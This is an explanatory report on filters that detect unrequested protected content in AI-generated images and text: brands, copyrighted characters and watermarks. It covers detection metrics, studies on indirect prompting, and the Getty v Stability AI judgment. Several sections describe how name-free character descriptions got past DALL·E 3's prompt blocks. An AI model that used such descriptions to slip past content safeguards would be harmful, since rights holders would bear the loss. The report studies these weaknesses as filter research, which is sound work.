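# Detecting unrequested harmful content in generative outputs when the harm depends on human perception

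## Output filters and harms that depend on human perception

An output filter is a program that checks what a generative AI model produces and then shows it, blocks it, alters it or sends it to a person for review. Companies that offer image, video and voice generators need filters because people could not review everything the models make. By November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with one company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Much filtering targets sexual, violent or hateful material. This report covers content that belongs to somebody, such as a film studio's character, a drinks company's bottle, a photo agency's watermark or a singer's voice. Such material is *unrequested content* when it appears in an output whose prompt neither named nor sought it.

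Whether unrequested content is harmful often depends on how people perceive it. A *perception-dependent harm* occurs only if people recognise what they see or hear, or associate or confuse it with something else. To detect one, a filter has to predict human reactions from pixels or sound waves.

### One request, from prompt to image

A *prompt filter* checks a request to an image generator before any image is made. The simplest kind searches for forbidden words. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of image generators, includes one with 440 terms for logos and 198 for cartoon characters. Such a filter can block a request for "Coca-Cola", but it has nothing to match in "a cold bottle of cola on a café table", which contains no brand name.

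More sophisticated prompt filters also miss harmful content that appears only in the output. The image-generation platform Scenario sells companies an add-on that checks prompts and uploaded images for characters, brands, celebrities and artists' styles. Scenario's help page, *IP Detection*, says the add-on allows the phrase "a caped superhero" because it is generic. That is a fair reading of the request, but the check runs before generation, so it will not catch Batman's cowl and chest emblem if the model draws them. Some designers choose to be lenient at this stage. The research system *InGuard* (2026) rates every prompt for pornography, gore and controlled intellectual property, but a high rating for intellectual property never blocks a request by itself.

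The prompt then reaches the model. In the common *diffusion* design, the model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture that fits the text. The user didn't specify the bottle's shape, so the shape comes from patterns in the training pictures, and many pictures of cola show Coca-Cola.

The output filter acts next, after the image is generated and before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks at every stage. A language model screens the request and can refuse it. A second model, trained to reason about safety policies, checks the text and images going into the generator and then the finished picture. Only that last check could catch a bottle nobody asked for. OpenAI's published test results for the system cover sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and several other categories, but not trademarks or copyrighted characters.

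### Embeddings, scores and thresholds

Comparing pictures pixel by pixel works poorly because moving a bottle slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. Most modern filters therefore start by computing an *embedding*, a list of numbers (often hundreds) that a neural network derives from an image or a text so that items with related content get similar lists. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, with two photographs of bottles close together and a photograph of a tractor far away. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, describe embeddings as mappings that preserve semantic relationships. The network's training determines which relationships are preserved, and they may not be the ones that matter to a trademark lawyer.

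A *classifier* then turns the embedding into a score. The content-moderation company Hive describes this process in *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for its tool that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The software computes an embedding of the image and deletes the image. The classifier then uses only the embedding to give each class a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other filters measure how close the embedding is to stored reference points. Q16, an image filter that *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests, compares each picture with learned points for risky and harmless content and picks the closer match.

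The filter makes a decision by comparing the score with a *threshold*, a cut-off that its designer or operator chooses. Scores from different filters have no common scale. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, one text filter has a threshold of 0.5 and another has a threshold of 9.0131. In a sample result from Scenario, the filter finds "Batman" in a prompt with a confidence of 0.95. This is the program's rating of its own match, not the share of people who would recognise Batman in the picture. Until somebody compares such ratings with the answers of real viewers, we can use them only to rank matches, such as placing one rated 0.95 above one rated 0.90.

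### Harms fixed by fact and harms fixed by perception

For some content, people have judged the harm before the filter runs. Child-protection organisations keep lists of *hashes*, digital fingerprints of abuse images that reviewers have already verified, and a filter looks up each new file's hash in these lists. Even the smallest edit to a file completely changes its cryptographic hash. A perceptual hash, as *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) explains, stays similar when someone resizes, crops or compresses the picture. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends perceptual hashing to developers for this reason, and OpenAI uses hash matching itself to find known material. A perceptual hash tests whether two files hold the same picture, not how people perceive it.

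Hash lists cover only known files, so companies use classifiers for new images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that classifiers can only estimate whether an image might be CSAM. The harm of CSAM, however, does not depend on a viewer recognising anything or inferring who made the image, and possessing it is a crime in most of the world.

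A filter cannot match the cola bottle to a known file because the generator has made a new picture, and even a complete list of what the picture contains would not settle whether people would recognize the brand. Coca-Cola's curved bottle and BMW's "kidney" grille identify their brands without any lettering. Lawyers call the look of a product or its packaging *trade dress* when it identifies the maker. Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025), in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, digitally removed the badges from 99 generated pictures of BMWs and gave the pictures to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model named the brand in all 99, though a filter that searched only for logos would have missed them all.

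That experiment tested what a model recognizes, but the harm depends on what people recognize. Shoppers might take an unlabeled bottle, half in shadow, for Coca-Cola's, while people who have never come across the brand would not, even though the picture is the same.

### Recognition, similarity and confusion

"Looks like Coca-Cola" can mean at least three things, and a filter built for one of them may be useless for another.

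*Recognition* happens when a viewer identifies a particular character, brand or person from memory. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) tests ways to stop generators from drawing protected characters, and uses only human evaluators who already know the characters. A random sample of the public would probably have recognised fewer of them. *Similarity* is how alike two items are when someone compares them, which requires no memory of either. *Confusion* is a mistaken belief about who made or sponsored something, or who is affiliated with it.

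People often recognise a product, see a likeness to it and believe its maker was involved, all in the same case. The artist Rothschild sold "MetaBirkins", digital images of fuzzy Hermès Birkin bags. People could recognise the bag and see the likeness, and some believed that Hermès was involved. A jury found the use misleading and Hermès won $133,000, according to National Law Review's *Trademark Risks in the AI Age* (2025).

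Each can also occur alone. Recognition occurs alone when most people think of Mickey Mouse on seeing three black discs, a large one with two small ones on top. The discs have hardly a line in common with a Disney drawing, and nobody would suppose that Disney made a child's doodle of them. Similarity occurs alone when a generator produces a near-copy of an obscure photographer's picture of a harbour. Anyone who puts the two side by side will see the match, but ordinary viewers recognise nothing and form no view about who took it. Confusion occurs alone when a generated advertisement carries an invented gold seal reading "officially licensed". The seal resembles no real one and calls no brand to mind, yet some viewers will wrongly conclude that a rights holder approved the product. Whether any trademark owner could sue over it is a separate question.

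The dispute over Bad Spaniels shows how confusion differs from similarity and recognition. VIP Products sells Bad Spaniels, a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, with "Old No. 2" in place of "Old No. 7". The joke depends on buyers recognising the bottle. Baker Donelson's *Bad Spaniels, Good Law* reports the trial court's view that the toy closely mimicked the whiskey's trade dress, but that the humour was enough to dispel likely confusion. A filter that scores similarity would flag a picture of this toy, but scoring confusion would require it to account for the joke.

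### Whose perception counts in law

Infringement under American trademark law depends on *likelihood of confusion*, meaning whether relevant consumers, roughly the people who might buy goods of that kind, would probably mistake the source, sponsorship or affiliation of something. The owner must also have a valid mark and show that someone used it in commerce without permission. National Law Review notes that good faith is no defence, so a business that adopts an AI-made logo can be liable even if it doesn't know that the logo resembles another. Owners of famous marks can also sue, without showing confusion, for *dilution*, which means weakening a mark's distinctiveness or harming its reputation.

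In copyright, the test is *substantial similarity*, meaning whether a work takes enough protected expression from another to infringe. Courts often judge this from the perspective of an "ordinary observer". Mukherjee and Chang think this standard has become untenable, because people in one study told AI-generated art from human art only about 58 percent of the time. That inference seems too quick, since someone who is bad at guessing whether a machine made a picture could still be good at judging whether it copies another. For a person's face or voice, the usual question is whether people who would know the person can identify them from the output.

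Courts apply these tests case by case, and the results can change greatly, as they did in the Bad Spaniels litigation. In 2018 the trial judge gave "prevailing weight" to a survey in which 29 percent of potential buyers were likely to be confused, and found infringement. In January 2025, after the Supreme Court had sent the case back, the same judge gave the same survey "little weight" and rejected the infringement claim, as JD Supra (2025) describes. Jack Daniel's still won on dilution, but an appeals court reversed that ruling on 4 August 2026, according to the legal blog post *not with a bang, but with a whimper of whipped dogs* (2026).

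A filter's output is not a legal finding, although some technical work treats it as one. *AMCR* (2025), a framework for assessing copyright risk in image generators, computes a similarity score between a generated image and a protected one and treats any score above a threshold as infringement. A court would also consider which parts of the original are protected by copyright and whether an exception such as fair use applies. A filter is even less able to settle trademark cases, because it runs before anyone has put the image on a product or shown it to a buyer, so much of what a court would weigh has not happened yet. Scenario claims less for its own tool, which it calls "a risk signal".

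### Counting a filter's errors

In this example, a model generates 100 pictures of drinks. People recognise a real brand's bottle in 20 of them, and those 20 count as harmful. A filter checks all 100 pictures.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 80 |
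| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

*Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of harmful images that the filter flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless images that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are harmful, here 16 of 24, or about 67 percent. If the operator lowers the threshold, the filter might flag 19 of the harmful images and 24 of the harmless ones. Sensitivity would rise to 95 percent, but the false-positive rate would triple to 30 percent and precision would fall to about 44 percent. Precision also falls when harmful images are rarer, even if the filter stays the same.

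Someone must first label each picture as harmful or not. Reviewers have already done this for verified abuse images. For bottles, a researcher must ask people whether they recognise the brand, and decide how many have to recognise it before a picture counts as harmful. If 30 viewers in 100 name the brand, the picture could reasonably go in either row, and every figure below the table depends on that choice.

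Published figures are hard to compare unless the reader knows which of these rates they report. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results from two companies that tried a new OpenAI classifier. Reviewers at one company confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags, which is precision. The other company found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations, which is sensitivity. OpenAI also estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. For example, if the old tool raised 100 flags and 30 were correct, the new one would raise 52 flags with the same 30 correct, so precision would rise from 30 to 58 percent while sensitivity stayed the same.

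Average sensitivity can also hide differences between racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the same classifier's main signal detected about 61 percent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other groups reported. Brand detectors can also produce false positives. The vision-language model that identified all 99 BMWs without their badges also reported a brand in about 21 percent of the unbranded pictures that Malarz and colleagues gave it.

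The measured miss rate also depends on the denominator. In tests with prompts written to provoke violations, OpenAI found that 1.09 percent of prompts to one of its image models resulted in an unsafe image being shown. Another 77 percent led to safe images, and the safeguards blocked the remaining 21.9 percent. If every block stopped something unsafe, the safeguards missed 1.09 out of 22.99, or nearly 5 percent of the unsafe cases.

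## Protected content that appears without being requested

Protected content is unrequested only if the prompt doesn't ask for the character, brand or person by name and the user isn't trying to get it by other means. A program can check a prompt for names, but it can only estimate what the user wanted.

A user who types "Mario" has requested Mario, the plumber from Nintendo's video games. Disney and Universal's lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney involves prompts that name a character in this way. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) gives the example "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". If a user asks for "a plumber who isn't Mario" and Mario appears anyway, he is unrequested even though the prompt contains his name, because the user asked for someone else.

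A prompt can request a protected character without naming them. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) instructed a language model to write 60-word descriptions of famous characters without using their names. A user is very unlikely to write 60 words about a red cap, blue overalls and a bushy moustache by accident, so a Mario produced this way counts as requested. Vermillio, a company that sells detection of protected content, used a similar prompt to make pictures for The Guardian. It asked for a famous "double '0' agent" in a tuxedo from a spy film by Ian Fleming, which can only mean James Bond.

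The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario in tests by He and colleagues, but the intent behind it is unclear. One user might type it to get around a block on Mario's name, and another might want a retro-looking flyer for a plumbing firm. If Mario appears on a balloon in a picture of "a street market at dusk", however, the user clearly didn't ask for him. Watermarks are a similarly clear case, since few people want one in their picture. A UK court found that some of Stability AI's models had produced imitations of Getty Images' watermark, as Barry Sookman's *Trademark infringement and AI the Getty and Cohere cases* (2025) describes.

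A filter that checks only the prompt cannot distinguish the evader from the plumbing firm, because both send the same text. The same prompt can also produce different pictures, depending on the random noise. An output filter can analyse the picture and estimate whether people would recognise Mario, whether or not the user wanted him there. Intent still matters in choosing a response, because a refusal may suit the evader, while the plumbing firm would be better served by a new picture with a different plumber. Users who get a character by accident may still be legally liable, according to He and colleagues.

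### Why ordinary words produce a particular character

*Indirect anchoring* is He and colleagues' term for prompting a model to produce a character without naming it. The term covers both deliberate descriptions and innocent requests, so it is broader than unrequested content.

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Captions for pictures of Mario often contain his name, and also words like "plumber" and "videogame". Training adjusts the model so that a caption's words produce pictures like the one they came with. "Videogame" alone could produce pictures of thousands of things. But very few games have a famous plumber, so most training pictures that fit both words probably show Mario.

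To find the words with the strongest pull, He and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for 50 words related to each character. They then ranked words in three ways:

- *Embedding similarity* compares each word's embedding with that of the character's name, using the generator's own text encoder. The score is the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. Words with the highest scores come first.
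- *Co-occurrence* counts the documents that contain both the word and the name. The researchers counted in LAION-2B, a large public set of image captions, and in three collections of ordinary text.
- *Language-model ranking* is a baseline that simply takes the first words a language model gives for the character.

When image generators were given the top words without the character's name, words that often appeared with the name in LAION captions produced the most characters in most comparisons. They generally worked better than words from the ordinary text collections, which fits the idea that models learn links between words and characters from captions. But words that often accompany Mario's name also tend to describe him well, which might explain some of their success.

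Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, because they changed the captions themselves. They collected 125 pictures with clear Pepsi branding, changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" in the captions, and duplicated the pictures to make 500. They then trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on these and about 100,000 ordinary captioned pictures. After four passes through the data, 3.4 percent of the pictures generated from prompts that said only "cola" had a Pepsi logo that people could recognise directly. This rose to 29.0 percent after six passes and 54.8 percent after ten, so the model had come to associate an ordinary word with a brand even though only about one training picture in 200 came from the Pepsi set.

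### Measuring it with 50 characters

He et al. chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and SpongeBob SquarePants. They ran most of their tests on Playground v2.5, an open image model, and generated one picture per character in each run.

Their main metric, DETECT, is the number of characters that an automated detector finds. Each picture scores d = 1 if the detector finds the intended character and d = 0 if not, so

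DETECT = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀.

A model could get a perfect DETECT score of 0 by drawing blank squares. The researchers therefore added CONS, which measures whether the picture still shows the general kind of thing the user wanted. For Mickey Mouse, that is "cartoon mouse". A vision-language model receives the picture with the question "Does this figure show a cartoon mouse?", and its probability of answering "Yes" is the score c. CONS is the average over all the characters:

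CONS = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₅₀) / 50.

Prompts with the characters' correct names gave a CONS of about 0.75. Replacing three letters in each name lowered it to about 0.33. The researchers therefore use these two figures as high and low reference points.

The researchers used GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model, as the detector and asked it whether the picture contained any copyrighted character and, if so, which one. They describe the underlying question as whether a character is "so similar as to be recognized", which mixes similarity with recognition. GPT-4V had no original to compare the picture with, so DETECT measures recognition by a machine, not confusion about who made the picture.

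To check the detector, six of the researchers labelled 200 generated pictures. GPT-4V's labels matched the majority label on 165 of them (82.5 percent). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.648. Most pairs of human raters had kappas between 0.6 and 0.8. On a second set of 50 characters, accuracy was 80 percent, but kappa fell to 0.52. Changing the question to name a specific character lowered accuracy on the original 200 pictures to 69 percent.

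He and colleagues argue that these errors don't change which methods work best. That seems reasonable for the large differences they found, but the exact counts are less reliable. The raters had also helped run a study about famous characters, so they probably recognised more of them than a random group of adults would.

| Prompt given to Playground v2.5 | Characters detected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
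| Character's name | 30 |
| Name with one letter replaced | 8 |
| Name with three letters replaced | 1 |
| 60-word description, no name | 24 |
| 5 keywords from LAION captions, no name | 20 |
| 20 keywords, no name | 28 |

Prompts with names produced about 60 percent of the characters, and prompts with descriptions produced about 48 percent. In a separate set of runs, descriptions produced an average of 21 characters instead of 24. Twenty keywords produced nearly as many characters as the name, while a single wrong letter in the name prevented most of the characters from appearing. On this model, a word filter that catches only correctly spelled names would therefore miss very few characters because of typing errors, but many because of prompts that use ordinary words instead of names.

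The same thing happened in a commercial product, OpenAI's DALL·E 3. It blocked prompts that named the characters, but some of the 60-word descriptions got through and produced pictures that closely resembled the characters.

These figures don't measure how often ordinary users get a character they didn't want. The descriptions were written to get the character, so strictly speaking none of those 24 was unrequested. The keywords are closer to innocent prompts, but the researchers selected them for their links to each character, and few people would type 20 such words together by chance. The two-word Mario prompt is more worrying because somebody could easily write it with no character in mind.

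### Changing the prompt to keep characters out

DALL·E 3 rewrites users' prompts before generating images. To imitate this, He and colleagues took a version of DALL·E's instructions that people had extracted from the system, adapted it to stress copyright, and gave it to GPT-4. When the original prompt was a character's name, rewriting reduced the number of detected characters from 30 to 14. CONS rose from 0.75 to 0.80, perhaps because the new prompts were more detailed.

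Their rewritten prompt for "Mario" suggests why so many characters still appeared after rewriting. It omits his name but describes a man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, so it still serves as an indirect anchor. Across all the characters, rewritten prompts that failed contained an average of 0.667 of the top five LAION keywords, compared with 0.387 for those that worked.

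The researchers also tried *negative prompts*, additional text used to steer the generator away from specified content at each step. The negative prompt "Copyrighted character" had no effect, leaving the number of detected characters at 30. Using the target's name reduced the count to 24, and adding ten keywords to the name reduced it to 21. Combining the name and keywords with prompt rewriting reduced it to about 4, with a CONS of 0.81. The same combination reduced the count from 33 to about 2 on Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 28 to 11 on the video model VideoFusion.

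These successes came from prompts that began with a character's name, so the character to avoid was already identified. When the prompt was five LAION keywords, adding the correct name as a negative prompt cut the count only from about 20 to 12. When the prompt was a description, the count fell from 21 to 10. In a real product, someone would also have to work out the right name from a prompt that doesn't contain it.

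He and colleagues showed that this is often possible for long descriptions. They took 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary image prompts, and asked a language model whether each one resembled a copyrighted character. The model was correct about 95 percent of the time, flagging 93.7 percent of the descriptions and 3.3 percent of the ordinary prompts. This is the best evidence for filters that read only the prompt, and it shows they can do much more than search for names.

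The usefulness of such a filter depends on how common these descriptions are. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts described a character, then at the rates above the filter would flag about 94 of them along with 329 ordinary prompts. Only 22 percent of its flags would be correct. Playground would have failed to draw about half of the described characters even without the filter. The test also used full descriptions, which give a language model far more information than "videogame, plumber" does. The prompt for the street market image with Mario on a balloon contains no clue that he would appear.

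### Logos in pictures of ordinary objects

Chang and colleagues came closer to testing innocent requests. They gave nine image models prompts about 30 everyday objects, such as "a girl holding a laptop" and "a girl drinking a can of cola". They generated 160 pictures per prompt with each open model and 20 with each closed one. They then repeated the test twice, once adding "with brand" to the prompts and once adding "without brand". This produced 79,200 pictures in total, and they checked the results by hand.

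Many objects never produced a logo. Others did so often, as these percentages of pictures with a clearly recognisable logo show:

| Model | Cola | Cola "without brand" | Laptop | Laptop "without brand" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 74 | 0 | 12 | 59 |
| Flux-1 | 59 | 49 | 24 | 59 |
| DALL·E 3 | 20 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 35 | 30 | 85 | 55 |
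| TongYiWangXiang | 70 | 85 | 20 | 35 |

The last four columns cover only two objects, but "without brand" also had mixed effects on other objects. With Midjourney, the phrase lowered the rate for all eight objects that had shown logos. With TongYiWangXiang, a Chinese model that received translated prompts, it raised the rate for nine objects and lowered it for one. Each of these rates comes from only 20 pictures, so one picture changes the rate by five percentage points. The rise for laptops in Stable Diffusion 3, from 12 to 59 percent of 160 pictures, is much too large to attribute to a few pictures.

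A likely reason is that the word "brand" is linked to pictures with logos, and some models handle "without" poorly. A negative prompt avoids this problem because the generator processes it separately, as something to move away from. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for Stable Diffusion 3 drawing no cola logos when the prompt said "without brand". That model's rate also fell to 3 percent when the prompt said "with brand", which suggests that small changes in wording can have effects that are hard to predict.

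Some of the prompts were more neutral than others. A laptop needs no logo, but "a luxury bag with monogram" nearly asks for a maker's mark, so the 96 percent rate for that prompt on Flux-1 is weak evidence of unrequested content. The count also excludes pictures that suggest a brand without showing a clear logo, such as those of BMWs whose badges Malarz and colleagues removed, so it probably understates how often people would recognise a brand.

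Better pictures seem to have made the problem worse. Among the Stable Diffusion models, the rate of cola logos was 9 percent in version 1.4 and zero in 2.1, then 41 percent in XL and 74 percent in 3. Chang and colleagues link the rise to greater realism. DALL·E 3 drew no Apple logos on laptops, and Chang and colleagues speculate that OpenAI might check for brands after generation and block some pictures. If so, an output filter did what changes to the prompt could not do reliably, though it let through logos on cola cans and bags of potato chips.

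### Brand names in generated text

Language models also introduce brands. *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark, tested four small open models with more than 5,300 core prompts about 20 brands, plus several additional sets. The models mentioned the target brand in 47 to 60 percent of their answers, as judged by another language model.

That range is a poor measure of unrequested mentions, because many of the prompts call for a brand name, such as "Name a brand of cola that is often sold in plastic bottles" or a question about which athletic brand uses the slogan "Just Do It". Even an ideal model would name a brand in reply. The scenario prompts, such as one for a scene in which a customer uses a loyalty app to get a free sandwich, are the best test of unrequested content. All four models made the fewest brand references in response to these prompts.

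The judge also checked for what Ożóg and colleagues call *textual trade dress*, meaning slogans, products and descriptions that identify a brand without naming it, such as a contoured bottle with a red label and white script. These cues appeared in 37 to 42 percent of answers. They were more common than brand names when the prompt contained a slogan or described a product.

Telling these models to avoid a brand worked better than adding "without brand" did for many image models. A fixed instruction not to generate the target brand reduced mentions of its name to between 3 and 20 percent, depending on the model. Textual trade dress fell less, to between 20 and 23 percent. The researchers' method, which searches for a better instruction for each brand and model, reduced names to between 1 and 9 percent and trade dress to between 10 and 22 percent. After either treatment, a filter that searched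 the answers for brand names would find fewer of them, but many indirect references would remain. It is uncertain whether readers would recognise those references, because the judge received a list of each brand's identifying features and most readers would have only their memory.

### Newer image and video models

The image models in these two studies are old by late 2026 standards. OpenAI has replaced DALL·E 3 with its Images 2 series, and Playground v2.5 dates from early 2024. The exact rates in the studies may be a poor guide to current products, but later tests have also found the same behaviour.

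*How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* (2025) found that leading visual generators could produce characters strikingly similar to those of Sony, Marvel and Nintendo, even when the prompt gave only descriptive details. A James Bond prompt that Vermillio tested for The Guardian also worked on newer image models. Vermillio compares a picture with a "neural fingerprint" of the character, and reported a match of 28 percent for ChatGPT's picture and 86 percent for Gemini's. Like the confidence ratings from Scenario's tool, these scores come from software and don't measure how many viewers would recognize the character. Because both tests used prompts that describe a character, they are stronger evidence that models still respond to indirect anchors than that protected characters appear by accident.

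For the most recent test, the start-up VN.ai examined 15 image and video models, including Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. The results appeared in its first quarterly report, which the film-industry publication Deadline covered in October 2026. According to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian summary of Deadline's story, every model produced a protected character at least once when the prompt didn't directly name that character, and Midjourney v8.1 reproduced studios' characters most often.

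VN.ai specialises in checking generative AI for copyright infringement, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies need such checks. "At least once" is also an easy threshold to meet. If a model produced an unnamed character in only one of every 1,000 attempts, a tester who made 3,000 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The finding makes it hard to argue that any of the 15 models had eliminated the problem, but it does not show how often each model failed.

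The report's larger percentages measure "brand safety" violations, such as characters in violent scenes, rather than unrequested protected content. VN.ai found these violations in 37 percent of text prompts for Midjourney. The figure was 55 percent for MiniMax H3 when it made videos from an existing image. A user who uploads a picture of a character and asks for a video has requested that character, even if the result is objectionable. Seedance's results improved noticeably after Hollywood studios formally demanded that ByteDance stop the infringements, so the developer was able to reduce at least some of these failures.

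## The unrequested watermarks in Getty Images v Stability AI

A user of Stable Diffusion 2.1 typed "photo of two girls hugging" and got a picture with an imitation Getty Images watermark. The user posted it on Reddit and wrote, "I didn't ask for that but it is mildly interesting". The fullest legal test so far of such unrequested marks is *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, the High Court's judgment of 4 November 2025 on Getty's claim against Stability AI, the company behind most versions of the model. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith discusses the Reddit post in her judgment.

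Getty licenses photographs and illustrations. Its websites overlay each picture with a grey banner reading Getty Images or, on a second site, iStock, and customers must pay for a clean copy. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its main copyright claims, partly because it had no evidence that Stability trained the models in the UK. It kept its trade mark claim and agreed not to rely on prompts that contained its brand names. Both sides accepted that ordinary users don't want watermarks, so the watermarks in the generated pictures were clearly unrequested, apart from those in pictures that Getty made for the trial.

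### How a model learns a watermark

Image generators mostly learn general patterns, but they can also memorise particular ones. The technical experts, Professor Farid for Getty and Professor Brox for Stability, agreed that the main cause is repetition. They cited a study that found memorisation of pictures with between 200 and 3,000 duplicates in the training data.

Getty's watermark appeared on many different photographs with many different captions, so the model could learn the watermark separately from any one picture. If a model saw a single watermarked photograph thousands of times, it would memorise the whole photograph. Stability admitted that about 12.3 million of Getty's items were in the English-language LAION-2B collection, which was part of the material from which developers drew training pictures.

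This makes it hard to predict which prompts will produce the banner. Typing a memorised photograph's caption may recover the photograph, but no single caption leads to the watermark. Some ordinary phrases do make it more likely. Users found that "vector art", a label for illustrations built from lines and shapes, often produced iStock's name, and in Getty's tests "news photo" sometimes produced Getty's. These phrases work much like the keywords that produced Mario in the tests by He and colleagues.

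The developers tried to remove watermarked pictures before training. For version 1.2, and probably for later versions, they used a detector to estimate each picture's probability of having a watermark, and kept only pictures rated below 50 percent. Brox could not say how many watermarked pictures remained. If the detector accurately rated a million pictures at 30 percent, for example, all million would pass and 300,000 would have watermarks. A lower cut-off would remove more watermarked pictures, but also more clean ones.

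Stability's staff repeatedly saw watermarks in generated images. Shortly before the first public release in August 2022, a prompt engineer reported them in perhaps one of every 20 to 25 architectural images. In March 2023, during the development of Stable Diffusion XL, an employee wrote that one early version was making a watermark "every other generation", but that he had not yet seen any from a newer version. By then, staff were removing Getty's watermarked pictures from the training data. They also discussed a model that kept adding random furniture to its pictures, and one of them thought this was somehow related to the "watermark killer".

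### Existence tests and prevalence tests

Getty ran *existence tests*, which search by any means for at least one watermark. Stability attempted a *prevalence test*, which estimates how often watermarks appear in normal use and therefore needs prompts that represent what users type.

| Test | Prompts | Models | Watermarked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty | Getty captions, reworded captions and invented prompts | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 2.0, 2.1 | 95 put in evidence |
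| Getty | 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce watermarks | XL and 1.6 | 0 |
| Stability, first test | 1,000 random user prompts, 4,000 images per model | 1.4, 2.1, XL, 1.6 | 0 |
| Stability, second test | 525 prompts that matched Getty captions, about 2,100 images per model | 1.4, 2.1, XL, 1.6 | 0, or possibly 1 |

Getty's witness Ms Varty chose most of the prompts in Getty's tests. She copied long captions from Getty's websites, wrote others in the same style, and made up short prompts such as "Vector art spaceship". Farid also had ChatGPT reword some of the captions. Ms Varty accepted that she was only interested in getting watermarks, even if the pictures were ugly or absurd. The 95 images prove that the older models could produce watermarks, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Both experts agreed that Getty's prompts "likely over-estimate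 the general prevalence of watermarks", because the models had been trained on pictures with the copied captions.

Getty replied that real users also paste in captions, perhaps to get something like a Getty picture without paying. It had some evidence from its own image generator, where 690 of 470,000 prompts matched at least five words of a caption. But 10,000 prompts from Stability's customers included only one such match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anybody might write. The judge therefore disregarded the captions, the reworded captions and the imitations. She accepted "vector art" because real users had typed it and got iStock watermarks. She accepted "news photo" because somebody had used it to make a watermarked picture of Donald Trump in jail, although that was with version 1.5, which was not part of the case.

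Stability took its 1,000 prompts at random from a public collection of prompts people had given early versions of Stable Diffusion. It made four images from each prompt with each of four models and found no watermarks. The test was much closer to normal use, but the collection may lean towards artists, who probably ask for fewer news photographs than other users. Brox agreed that the test likely underestimates how often watermarks appear, and said a million samples would have been better.

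Stability's test found no watermarks from any of the four models it covered. Two of those models, 1.4 and 2.1, belong to series that Stability accepted had produced watermarks for real users. A test of 4,000 images can therefore miss a problem that users do encounter.

### What zero watermarks in 4,000 images can rule out

The *rule of three* gives the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with finding nothing. Suppose each image has a probability p of containing a watermark, independently of the others. The probability that n images contain none is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5 percent:

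(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test of this size would have found at least one watermark more than 95 percent of the time.

If all 4,000 images were independent, the bound would be 3/4,000, or 0.075 percent. But four images from the same prompt are not fully independent, because the prompt strongly affects the chance of a watermark. A prompt containing "vector art" might produce several watermarks, while one for an oil painting of a dragon might produce none, however many times it is repeated. In the extreme case, where the four images from a prompt always either all have watermarks or all lack them, the test has only 1,000 independent results and the bound rises to 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. The correct bound is between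 these two figures.

Even these low rates can produce many watermarked images. In ten million images, a rate of 0.075 percent would mean 7,500 with watermarks, and 0.3 percent would mean 30,000. An article in evidence estimated that people were making 2 million images a day through Stability's official channels, which is ten million in five days.

The true rate could be far below the bound. If one image in 10,000 had a watermark, 4,000 independent images would contain no watermarks about 67 percent of the time, yet ten million images would contain about 1,000 watermarked ones. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. One American user told Getty about a prompt that put an iStock watermark on "well over 50%" of the images, a rate that an average over random prompts would not have shown.

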